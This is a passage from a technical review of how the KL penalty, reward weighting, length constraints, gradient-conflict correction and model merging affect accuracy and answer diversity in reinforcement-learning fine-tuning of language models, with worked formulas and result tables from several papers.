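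When they moved the starting point back in stages, accuracy dropped at each change, so they mixed starting points of all difficulties. With Llama2-7B, the mixed version averaged 4.1 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on eight reasoning tasks. They list one β per kind of task rather than per method, so the gain doesn't seem to come from a weaker penalty. But the method needs a correct worked solution to every training problem, and the result is from 2024, with a model much weaker than current ones.

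### A sweep on tasks with several correct answers

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested a range of KL coefficients on tasks where each question has more than one solution. Their checker identifies which solution an answer represents as well as whether it is correct. They could therefore measure diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same question are different solutions.

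They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and penalised divergence from the starting model. The six values of β ran from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared these runs with a replay method, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all the stored solutions equally. At β = 0.3, the results on two of the tasks were very different:

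| Task | Method | Pass@8 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |

In MathIR, the model solves an equation by choosing a sequence of up to four operations from a menu of six. Most of the 1,554 possible sequences fail to isolate the unknown. In PantryPlan, the model chooses which of six ingredients to use in a snack that meets nutritional limits. There are only 64 possible selections, and an average of 18 are valid, so a random guess would be right about 28% of the time.

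The starting model had less to learn on PantryPlan, and its correct answers were already varied (diversity 0.91), so staying close to that model was a good strategy. The high diversity after training also fits the formula for the best policy, in which equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions.

MathIR required a larger change. Even an untrained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters had a pass@8 of only 0.227 on it, compared with 0.88 on PantryPlan. The smaller model's poor result at β = 0.3 probably reflects the strength of the penalty more than a lack of correct samples. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the smaller model without a penalty, 36% of its MathIR groups contained both correct and wrong answers it could learn from, the highest share among their five tasks.

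The gap between 0.207 and 0.816 still overstates the harm from the penalty, because replay adds a training signal of its own. Comparing different values of β avoids this problem. A higher β preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8, on average across the three tasks where the researchers could measure the starting model's diversity.

The results on other tasks were also mixed. On a graph-colouring task, none of the penalties matched replay's combination of accuracy and diversity. The penalty achieved a better combination than replay on a task of writing short Python functions, where the starting model's correct answers were already varied. There may be no single β that suits all of these tasks.

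### Training without the penalty

*DAPO*, published in March 2025, makes the best-known argument for removing the KL penalty, which is that learning long chains of reasoning takes a model far from its starting point anyway. The paper doesn't measure how much removing the penalty helped. It reports that the AIME 2024 score rose from 30% to 50% as its developers added techniques to GRPO one after another, but removing the penalty isn't one of those steps.

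More direct evidence comes from Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*. Their method, GPSO, samples answers to each problem under four different instructions, such as to check the reasoning or to try several solutions. It then trains only on the answers from the instruction that gave the highest accuracy. They ran GPSO with and without a KL penalty on two models and averaged the scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

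| Model | Before training | GPSO with KL | GPSO without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 43.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2 | 45.2 | 47.1 |

Removing the penalty added 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one. With the penalty, the smaller model improved less than a quarter as much as it did without it, and the larger one about half as much. Both models scored higher without the penalty on all three tests.

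The differences are small for tests of this size. Each AIME score comes from four answers to each of 30 problems, so the smaller model's 4.1-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to five more correct answers out of 120. Another 7-billion-parameter run gives an idea of the noise. It kept the KL penalty but left out the method's central idea, selecting the best instruction. It scored 46.5, which is 1.3 points higher than the full method with the same penalty.

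Wang and colleagues don't state the value of β, so the experiment can't show whether any KL penalty would have hurt or only one of that strength. They also report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points without the four instructions, but that run used the KL penalty and the full method it was compared with did not. With the penalty in both runs, the loss is 2.9 points.

Some runs become unstable or lose diversity without the KL penalty. A developer may therefore want to retain the penalty but stop it from keeping the model close to its starting point.

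### Moving the reference policy

NVIDIA did this when it trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Wang and colleagues later used. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe a long training run on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used K3 in the loss with β = 0.0001.

They argue that removing the penalty makes sense mainly for base models, which have not yet learned to write coherent reasoning. Their starting model could already do this, and they found that a small penalty helped keep training stable. But as the policy moved away from the reference, the penalty could dominate the loss and leave little room for further learning.

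To solve this, they periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy, as DeepSeek had done, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. At each reset, they also cleared the optimiser's state, the record of past gradients that it uses to set the size and direction of each update.

The formula for the best policy shows what a reset of the reference does. It returns the divergence to zero, so the next stage can multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) again. Suppose β is 0.5, the original model is right 0.1% of the time, and each stage reaches its best policy before the next reset:

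| Stages completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

Completing n stages at β leads to the same policy as completing one at β/n, so five stages at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1. Resets therefore let the policy move further from the original model, but gradually, and developers can check the model before each one. If they need the penalty to keep the policy within the range where a learned reward model is reliable, repeated resets can eventually take it outside that range.

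NVIDIA's clearest evidence comes from the first reset. When the researchers continued the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset the reference model and the optimiser and resumed with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. Later stages are harder to interpret because the researchers also added training data, penalised answers that didn't end properly, changed the number of answers sampled per prompt and raised the token limit. The whole recipe raised average mathematics accuracy by about 15 points.

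Even the first reset doesn't show that moving the reference policy helped. With β = 0.0001, the idealised formulas put almost no limit on learning, even for a question that the original model gets right once in a million attempts. Sudden jumps in the estimated divergence could still have disrupted the updates, and *Scaling Up RL* reports such jumps in some runs. But clearing the optimiser's state could have restored progress by itself. Resetting only the reference in one run and only the optimiser in another would show which mattered.

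## Why a weak KL penalty can also reduce exploration

Lowering β lets a policy move further from the reference policy, which can help it find new answers but can also let it drop old ones. It can drop them because, when several answers earn the same reward, the KL penalty is the only term in the objective that distinguishes a policy that gives all of them from one that always gives the same answer.

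### Equal rewards leave the odds unchanged

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a policy would look like if training succeeded completely. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, and compare two answers:

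π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If two correct answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and β drops out. If one is 100 times as likely as the other under the reference policy, the same is true under the best policy, however weak the penalty.

Suppose the reference policy gives a common correct answer 10% of the time, a rare correct one 0.1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policies are:

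| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.23% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 0.93% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.99% | about 0% |

The simple view holds in the upper part of the table, where weakening the penalty makes the rare answer ten times as common and raises the chance that a group of 16 samples contains it from 1.6% to 15%. All of that gain comes from removing wrong answers, so once they are gone, lowering β further does not make the rare answer more common.

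"Mode collapse" is a strong term for this case, since the best policy favors some correct answers over others no more than the reference policy did. If correctness is the only reward, the best policy's success rate on a question is never below the reference policy's, so its pass@k can't be lower either, for any k. The equal-reward argument therefore explains why training fails to promote neglected solutions, but not runs in which pass@k falls below its starting value. Such a drop requires reward differences among correct answers or training that doesn't reach the best policy.

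### How a small auxiliary term selects one answer

Length and style terms give correct answers different rewards. For example, with a penalty of 0.001 per token, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns 0.1 more than a correct answer of 400 tokens. In this example, the reference policy is 100 times as likely to produce the longer answer.

| β | Factor in favour of the shorter answer | Odds, longer to shorter |
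|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 37 to 1 |
| 0.03 | 28 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 1 to 220 |

The two answers are equally likely only when β is about 0.022. Above or below that value, one of them dominates, so weakening the penalty mostly shifts probability from the answer the reference policy prefers to the one with the higher reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³.

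One test of the formula used a policy that chooses among 100 options. Two groups of good options had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference policy gave more probability to the 0.75 group. According to the formula, the trained policy should give more probability to the 1.0 group once β falls below 0.132. In the test, this switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

These odds describe the endpoint of training, which a run of a few hundred steps may not approach. They also assume a penalty on the divergence of whole answers. Still, they show why a developer can't judge an auxiliary term only by comparing its size with the reward for correctness. A bonus a tenth as large as the reward for a correct answer can eliminate all but the shortest solution method without reducing accuracy.

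### Collapse without any reward gap

In a test with two equally good answers, the model lost more diversity than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Most runs reached nearly the full reward. But with an ordinary KL penalty, at several values of β, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. Usually that number was 1, which the starting model already preferred.

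According to the formula, the starting model's odds should have survived, and random sampling is probably part of the reason they did not. Suppose a policy gives 1 and 2 equally often, but a batch of eight contains five 1s and three 2s by chance. If the update reinforces every sampled answer, 1 becomes more common, and the next batch is drawn from the changed policy. These chance shifts favor neither answer on average, but they can accumulate until one answer is no longer sampled and so can no longer be reinforced.

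The KL penalty resists this drift in proportion to β. If the odds have moved from even to 100 to 1, the penalty gives the rarer answer a reward advantage of β · ln(100), which is 0.0046 points at β = 0.001 and 0.14 points at β = 0.03. An advantage of 0.14 isn't negligible, so drift may not fully explain why the runs with stronger penalties collapsed.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar loss of diversity in a simplified planning task. A model receives two nodes of a graph and must write a path between them, one node at a time. A valid path earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. In the experiments, a one-layer transformer learns paths through a 100-node graph and is tested on pairs of nodes that never appear in training.

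Plain policy gradient, the simplest reinforcement learning update, is provably equivalent in this setting to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct paths. Sampling still gives it an advantage over training on a fixed dataset, because the model can find valid paths that the dataset lacked. Without a KL penalty, the updates always lower the scores of steps that can't lead to the target, and errors on the training pairs disappear. But diversity falls throughout training, even after training accuracy reaches 100%.

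That late decline shouldn't carry over directly to GRPO. The proof covers updates without a baseline, which reinforce correct answers even when every answer in a group is correct. GRPO makes no update from such a group unless a length or tone term gives the answers different rewards, in which case it favours the answers that score best on that term.

### Rewarding the rarer correct answer

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the rewards so that the best policy gives all good answers equally often. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled answers:

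1. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the reference policy gives most often. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β · [ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

If the anchor is 100 times as likely as another good answer under the reference policy, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.046 at β = 0.01. In the formula for the best policy, that bonus becomes a factor of exp(4.6), or about 100, which cancels the anchor's advantage under the reference policy. Such a small bonus is enough because a weak penalty magnifies small reward gaps, which is also how a length term can remove alternatives.

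MARA can't help with a correct answer that the model never samples. It also treats every sequence of tokens as a separate answer, so a rare wording of a familiar solution earns a bonus just as a new solution does. Longer answers also gain, because each extra token lowers the answer's probability. If the reference policy gives each extra token a probability of 70%, a correct answer that is 300 tokens longer earns another 0.11 points at β = 0.001, which could work against a length penalty.

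On the task with two numbers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model. They sampled ten answers to each test prompt, scored them with a different reward model and estimated how many distinct ideas they contained:

| Training | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct ideas |
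|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with the usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the test reward and 0.25 for distinct ideas, so with the usual penalty, MARA's lead over RLOO in distinct ideas is within the noise. With forward KL, which reverses the direction of the divergence, the lead is about two standard errors. Another measure of diversity, based on differences in meaning, was highest before training, and neither version of MARA scored higher than GRPO on it.

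The results on designing drug molecules are weaker. In the main comparison on the harder of two tasks, MARA found 1,235 molecules above the stricter quality threshold, compared with 1,098 for the standard method. An appendix reports results for different values of a tuning parameter in the training algorithm. At its best setting, the standard method found 1,488 molecules, more than MARA found at any setting.

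### When the model cannot represent the best policy

The formula for the best policy assumes that the model can express any distribution over answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the case where it can't.

If rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no such limit, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as β shrinks toward 0. The filtered model is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. It is always right and as varied as the reference policy's correct answers, so a vanishingly small penalty would be ideal. At exactly β = 0, however, the filtered model is no longer the only optimal policy.

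Language models may be unable to reproduce the filtered model. A check can depend on the answer as a whole, while the model has to choose one token at a time. Repeating one memorised answer is much easier. For two policies that the model can express, the difference in score is

difference in accuracy − β · (difference in divergence from the reference)

Suppose a varied policy is right 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 2, while a concentrated one is right 99% of the time and has a KL divergence of 6. The concentrated policy scores higher once β falls below 0.01. A weaker penalty lets a small gain in accuracy outweigh a larger loss of variety.

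Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match, which holds for nine of the 27. The policy chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one, so it can't remember what it has to match. These are the results of training, with the entropy of the policy, which is about 2.0 for the filtered model:

| β | Entropy | Most frequent sequences |
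|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The policy's short memory explains only part of this collapse. A policy with this memory that is always correct can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, because each middle token can follow only one first token. But it could mix 000, 111 and 222 by choosing any first token and copying it twice. That mixture is also always correct and diverges less from the reference policy than 000 alone, so it scores higher at every positive β. Gradient ascent did not find it at β = 0.01, presumably because the KL term was too weak to bring the other two sequences back.

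The more varied policies that Dymetman compares with these are less accurate. Among them, the one with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model is right only about 39% of the time, barely above the starting 35%. In this example, most of the lost variety had to be given up to gain accuracy. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

### Whether the direction of the divergence matters

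The usual penalty for keeping a policy π close to a reference policy π₀ is KL(π ‖ π₀), called reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), mainly penalises π for giving low probability to answers that are common under π₀. Many researchers describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, and conclude that forward KL protects diversity.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that reverse KL actively narrows the policy, and that without the penalty, nothing stops the model from forgetting. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes this narrowing to reverse KL. Computing the exact forward KL to the ideal distribution would require samples from that distribution, which are not available. The paper instead trains the policy so that the probabilities it assigns to its own sampled answers match a target computed from their rewards.

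GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual intuition comes from models with little flexibility. A single bell curve can't fit a distribution with two peaks, so it settles on one peak under reverse KL and stretches across both under forward KL. A policy that can take any shape can fit both peaks with either KL. The result then depends on which distribution is optimal for the objective, and that is determined by the rewards, the reference policy and β as well as the divergence.

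With a forward KL penalty, they show, the best policy is β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference odds, so 100 to 1 stays 100 to 1 in this direction too. The two penalties differ when rewards differ. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0.9. The table shows how much probability the best policy leaves for the second answer:

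| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues say that the policy becomes more concentrated under both forward and reverse KL as β falls. But at β = 0.01, forward KL leaves about a thousand times as much probability on the answer with slightly lower reward as reverse KL does, so the direction matters a great deal when β is small and an auxiliary term gives correct answers different rewards. Forward KL preserves common wrong answers just as strongly, which limits accuracy.

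Dymetman's analysis suggests why the two sides disagree. GX-Chen and colleagues' reply depends on the policy being flexible, but a language model may resemble the bell curve more than they assume.

### What the forward-KL experiments compare

Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, changes the direction of the KL term and also applies the reward and the divergence term to different questions. Before training, they sample several answers to each question from the starting model and sort the questions by how often it succeeds. The policy trains on the reward with no KL penalty for questions the starting model rarely gets right. For questions the starting model almost always gets right, the policy gets no reward, only a divergence term that keeps it close to the starting model. This term is either forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative.

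For the mastered questions, Li and colleagues draw one final answer from the starting model and keep the question only if that answer is correct. The forward KL term then trains the policy to make the stored answers more likely. This amounts to supervised training on correct answers, which they call a rehearsal mechanism. Because the wrong answers are gone, the loss also approximates forward KL to Dymetman's filtered model, which he considers a workable target. But with only one stored answer per question, the data never include a second way to solve the same problem, so any variety has to carry over from other questions.

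Li and colleagues report higher pass@1 and pass@k with their method than with GRPO on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reverse KL or with no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The best policy under a reverse KL penalty never lowers the success rate on any question, so this loss must arise because training falls short of that policy. For example, updates for one question may damage answers to another, a problem that rehearsal addresses directly.

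In GX-Chen and colleagues' task with two numbers, by contrast, the forward KL penalty and the reward applied to the same prompt. Changing the direction of the KL penalty did not keep the model using both numbers, but MARA did with either direction. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible, since rehearsing mastered questions can prevent forgetting even if a forward KL penalty fails to balance two equally good answers.

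Neither experiment isolates the effect of KL direction. A fairer test would split the questions as DPH-RL does and compare forward and reverse KL on only the mastered ones. It would also require checking which estimator each run uses, because adding the K3 estimator to the loss has an effect close to that of forward KL, even if the run is labelled "reverse KL".

### Does a strong starting model make the penalty useful?

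Wang and colleagues claim that in planning, a KL penalty preserves diversity and helps on unseen problems if the starting model is reasonably capable, although it can reduce accuracy. This dependence on the starting model might explain why some developers find the penalty essential and others remove it, because keeping the policy close to a poor model blocks learning.

The coefficient sweep by d'Aliberti and colleagues fits this explanation, since a strong penalty did well on snack planning, where the starting model was already capable, and badly on equations, where it was not. The GPSO runs fit less well, because removing the penalty helped models that were already good at reasoning. However, those runs measured average accuracy, which the planning theory predicts the penalty will lower.

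In a viewpoint-search task, success was lower with a weaker KL penalty, falling from 24.8 before training to 15.0 with β = 0.05 and 9.4 with β = 0.01. The larger penalty did better even though the starting model was far from strong. But because training made the model worse at both settings, anything that slowed its change from the starting model would have helped, so the result doesn't show that the larger penalty improved exploration.

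Liao and colleagues' small video model is a similar case. It scored poorly before training, and a run without a KL penalty collapsed. The penalty seems to have kept training stable, which may matter as much for a weak model as for a strong one.

In all these cases, the starting model was better than what training would have produced without the penalty. That can happen even with a weak model if the reward is misleading or the updates are unstable. It can also happen with skills that the reward doesn't test, which may be why multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) have kept their general skills better when trained with the penalty. For NebulaExp-8B, the KL term had a negligible effect. One would expect this if the penalty is tiny compared with the reward, or if training is stable and changes the policy little, however strong the starting model is.

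Comparing published values of β can't settle the question, because the β needed to reach a given success rate depends on how accurate the starting model is. By Dymetman's calculation, the best policy is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. A direct test would be to train weak and strong checkpoints of one model on the same task, choose β for each so that both aim at the same success rate, and track pass@k as well as accuracy.

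## Ways to protect accuracy without a single weighted sum

COVER adjusts the reward weights during training, GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, and a conditioned reward rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. All three still train on one combined score, whose terms the developer has to balance. Three other families of methods depend less on that balance: setting a limit on an objective instead of a weight, correcting the update when the objectives' gradients oppose each other, and training models separately and combining them afterwards.

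### A limit instead of a weight

Suppose a developer wants the most accurate model whose answers average at most B tokens:

maximise E[r] subject to E[L] ≤ B

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the answer's length. The usual approach is to penalize excess length with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. During training, λ rises while the average answer length is over the limit and falls once it is not.

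In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to language models trained with several rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent. As either reward increased, a separate evaluation score, which averaged other automatic measures, rose and then fell.

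Their best method kept the policy close to the starting model while holding each reward near the level where the evaluation score peaked. The multipliers on the rewards could become negative, so training also lowered a reward that overshot its level. The researchers allowed each method ten preliminary runs for tuning, and this one scored higher than fixed weights. Setting the levels 10% higher or lower made the results worse, so a developer needs some access to the true measure of quality to find good ones.

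The multipliers can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method and replaces the smooth function that bounded the multipliers, because they stayed high for too long after the rewards had met their limits. Safe RLHF, another early constrained method, maximises helpfulness under a safety limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which proposes a rival method, describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than standard training.

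### Two steps of the update

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply the idea to answer length. (They are a different group from the NVIDIA researchers behind GDPO and DLER.) An answer's reward is r − λ·c, where

c = max((L − B)/B, 0)

After each batch, whose answers average L̄ tokens, the multiplier changes to

λ + η · (L̄/B − 1)

and the software keeps it between 0 and a cap Λ. Here is an invented example with B = 2,000, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0:

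1. The first batch averages 3,000 tokens, so λ becomes 0 + 0.1 · (1.5 − 1) = 0.05. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens now scores 0.95, while a correct answer of 2,000 tokens or fewer still scores 1.
2. The second batch averages 2,600 tokens, so λ becomes 0.05 + 0.1 · (1.3 − 1) = 0.08. The 4,000-token answer now scores 0.92.

If a later batch averages 1,800 tokens, λ falls by 0.01. Once λ reaches zero, the reward depends only on correctness. Liu and colleagues tested values of η from 0.001 to 0.01, so their multiplier moved far more slowly.

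The cap is B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer that training allows. If L_max is 4,000 tokens and B is 2,000, the cap is 1. Even at this cap, a correct answer of maximum length scores 0, so a short wrong answer can't outscore it.

It also matters that c is never negative. If c were (L − B)/B, it would penalize every token even below the limit, and giving up could again score higher than trying. When Liu and colleagues tried this version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered, presumably because λ falls when answers are under the limit.

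### What the length limit cost

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics. Training cut answers off at 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. The averages below cover four sets of mathematics problems, and the runs with a fixed λ used B = 1,000:

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 38.8% | 5,176 |
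| Correctness only | 48.4% | 29.6% | 3,484 |
| Fixed λ = 0.01 | 45.6% | 26.3% | 2,897 |
| Fixed λ = 0.05 | 41.5% | 21.7% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive λ, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 34.8% | 2,462 |
| Adaptive λ, B = 1,500 | 48.3% | 29.6% | 2,119 |
| Adaptive λ, B = 1,000 | 47.1% | 28.1% | 1,643 |

The adaptive multiplier with B = 1,000 gave answers about as long as the fixed λ of 0.05, but average accuracy was 5.5 points higher. This is better evidence for changing a weight during training than COVER's MATH-500 runs, because those included no comparison with other fixed weights.

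With B = 2,000, average accuracy fell by less than a point relative to the starting model, but it changed more on some benchmarks. It fell 4 points on AIME and 3 on OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems, and rose 4 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Tighter limits lowered accuracy further. Compared with correctness-only training, a limit of 1,000 tokens on the larger Qwen3-8B nearly halved answer length but lowered AIME accuracy from 37.5% to 30.4%.

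The limit applies to the average answer length in training, so answers to other questions can be longer. With B = 2,000, AIME answers averaged 3,976 tokens. The theoretical guarantee on accuracy is also weak, because it bounds the loss from the modified cost at B/L_max, which is 50 percentage points in this experiment.

The method adds little computation. Training was 19% faster than GRPO and used 22% less memory, because the answers were shorter.

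### Making accuracy the constraint

A developer can also reward brevity and make a minimum accuracy the constraint. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) does this on GSM8K, with further constraints on the answer's format. The weight on correctness rises while accuracy is below the minimum.

Because GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation, changing one multiplier also changes how much every other term counts. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately, as GDPO does. They compared this version, and one that adds the rewards first, with GDPO and a constrained form of PPO. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens for Qwen2.5-Instruct:

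| Model size | Constrained, rewards added first | Constrained, rewards normalised first | GDPO | Constrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% / 247 | 71.2% / 293 | 62.9% / 297 | 60.4% / 347 |
| 3 billion | 75.1% / 335 | 80.2% / 350 | 77.0% / 330 | 64.2% / 753 |
| 7 billion | 73.1% / 120 | 88.7% / 257 | 76.8% / 127 | 89.1% / 328 |

The smallest model gives the clearest comparison with GDPO, because the answers were almost equally long and the constrained run was 8 points more accurate. On the largest model, the 12-point gain came with answers twice as long, and GDPO might have done as well with more weight on correctness. No run rewarded correctness alone, so the table can't show how much the reward for brevity still reduced accuracy.

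### Correcting opposing gradients

An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that objective fastest. A small step changes an objective in proportion to the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient. In a model with two parameters, for example, the gradient for accuracy might be (1, 0) and the gradient for brevity (−2, 1).

With equal weights, the combined gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). Its dot product is −0.5 with the accuracy gradient and 1.5 with the brevity gradient, so following it reduces accuracy and improves brevity. A step of (0.1, 0.5) would instead improve accuracy by 0.1 and brevity by 0.3.

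Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) looks for such a step near the combined gradient. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, add a clipping rule to it. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute a gradient for every objective, and add them using the developer's weights w to get g₀.
2. Find a second set of weights p, also adding to one, that minimises G·g₀ + c·‖g₀‖·‖G‖, where G is the sum of the gradients under p.
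3. If an objective's p exceeds its w, lower it to w. This is the clipping rule.
4. Add to g₀ a correction that points in the direction of the clipped sum and has length c·‖g₀‖.

The constant c is at least 0 and less than 1, and it limits the size of the correction. With c = 0.8, the two gradients above give these results:

| Weight on accuracy | Update | Effect on accuracy | Effect on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
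| 0.5 | Weighted sum | −0.50 | +1.50 |
| 0.5 | Corrected, clipped or not | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| 0.8 | Weighted sum | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| 0.8 | Corrected, not clipped | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 0.8 | Corrected and clipped | +0.57 | −0.63 |

When accuracy has a weight of 0.8, the correction without clipping loses most of the accuracy gain in order to improve brevity. Clipping prevents this, but in this case brevity does slightly worse than under the plain weighted sum. The clipped method therefore follows the developer's weights more closely, but it is no longer guaranteed to help every objective.

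The correction is always shorter than g₀, so the update is zero only where g₀ is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that training converges to points where the gradient of the weighted sum is zero. The method can improve the path training takes, but it doesn't change the developer's combined score. If a model can only choose between a long correct answer and a short wrong one, the gradients for accuracy and brevity point in exactly opposite directions, and no correction can improve both.

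### Results on preference pairs

Chen and colleagues train on preference pairs rather than on rewards for sampled answers. Each pair contains a better and a worse existing answer to the same prompt. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with the reference policy as the starting point for the comparison. The better answer under one objective can be the worse one under the other. In their Reddit summarization data, the higher-quality summary was longer in 60% of 92,858 pairs.

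They tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, pairing quality with either conciseness or faithfulness to the source. When quality had a weight of 0.8 on the Llama model, all the methods improved quality, but only the corrected gradient also improved conciseness. These results measure how strongly the model prefers the better of two stored summaries, which may differ from the quality of the summaries it writes. For faithfulness, two judge models scored newly written summaries, and the corrected gradient again gave better combinations of the two objectives than the other methods.

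The results on safety were less consistent. Chen and colleagues used the corrected gradient to train Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with about 4 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless. GPT-5.1 then compared their answers with those from two rival methods. The corrected gradient won more than half the time in 18 of 24 comparisons, with win rates from 43% to 79%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give a margin of error of about ten points, so many of the smaller leads could be noise.

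None of these tasks measures whether an answer is correct, and the results may not carry over to GRPO, where the answers change as the policy does. The method also adds computation because it requires a separate gradient for each objective at every step, and the best c varied from 0.4 to 0.8 between models. It has little to correct when gradients don't oppose each other. In most of Lu and Jiang's measurements they didn't, and accuracy still fell.

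### Combining models after training

If training for short answers reduces accuracy, a developer may be able to restore it by merging the trained model with the original. DLER (Liu et al., NVIDIA) did this with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, whose AIME accuracy had fallen during training with a length limit. It subtracted the original parameters from the trained ones, kept the largest 25% of the changes, multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the original parameters.

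For example, suppose training raised a parameter from 0.500 to 0.530. The merged value is 0.521 if that change is among the largest quarter and 0.500 otherwise. The approach assumes that the large changes encode most of what the model learned about brevity. Simple averaging of the two models either recovered little accuracy or made answers much longer.

| Test set | Original | After DLER | Merged |
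|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 66.4% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| AMC | 88.3% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Minerva | 52.4% | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 64.3% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
| Average tokens | 5,996 | 2,735 | 3,237 |

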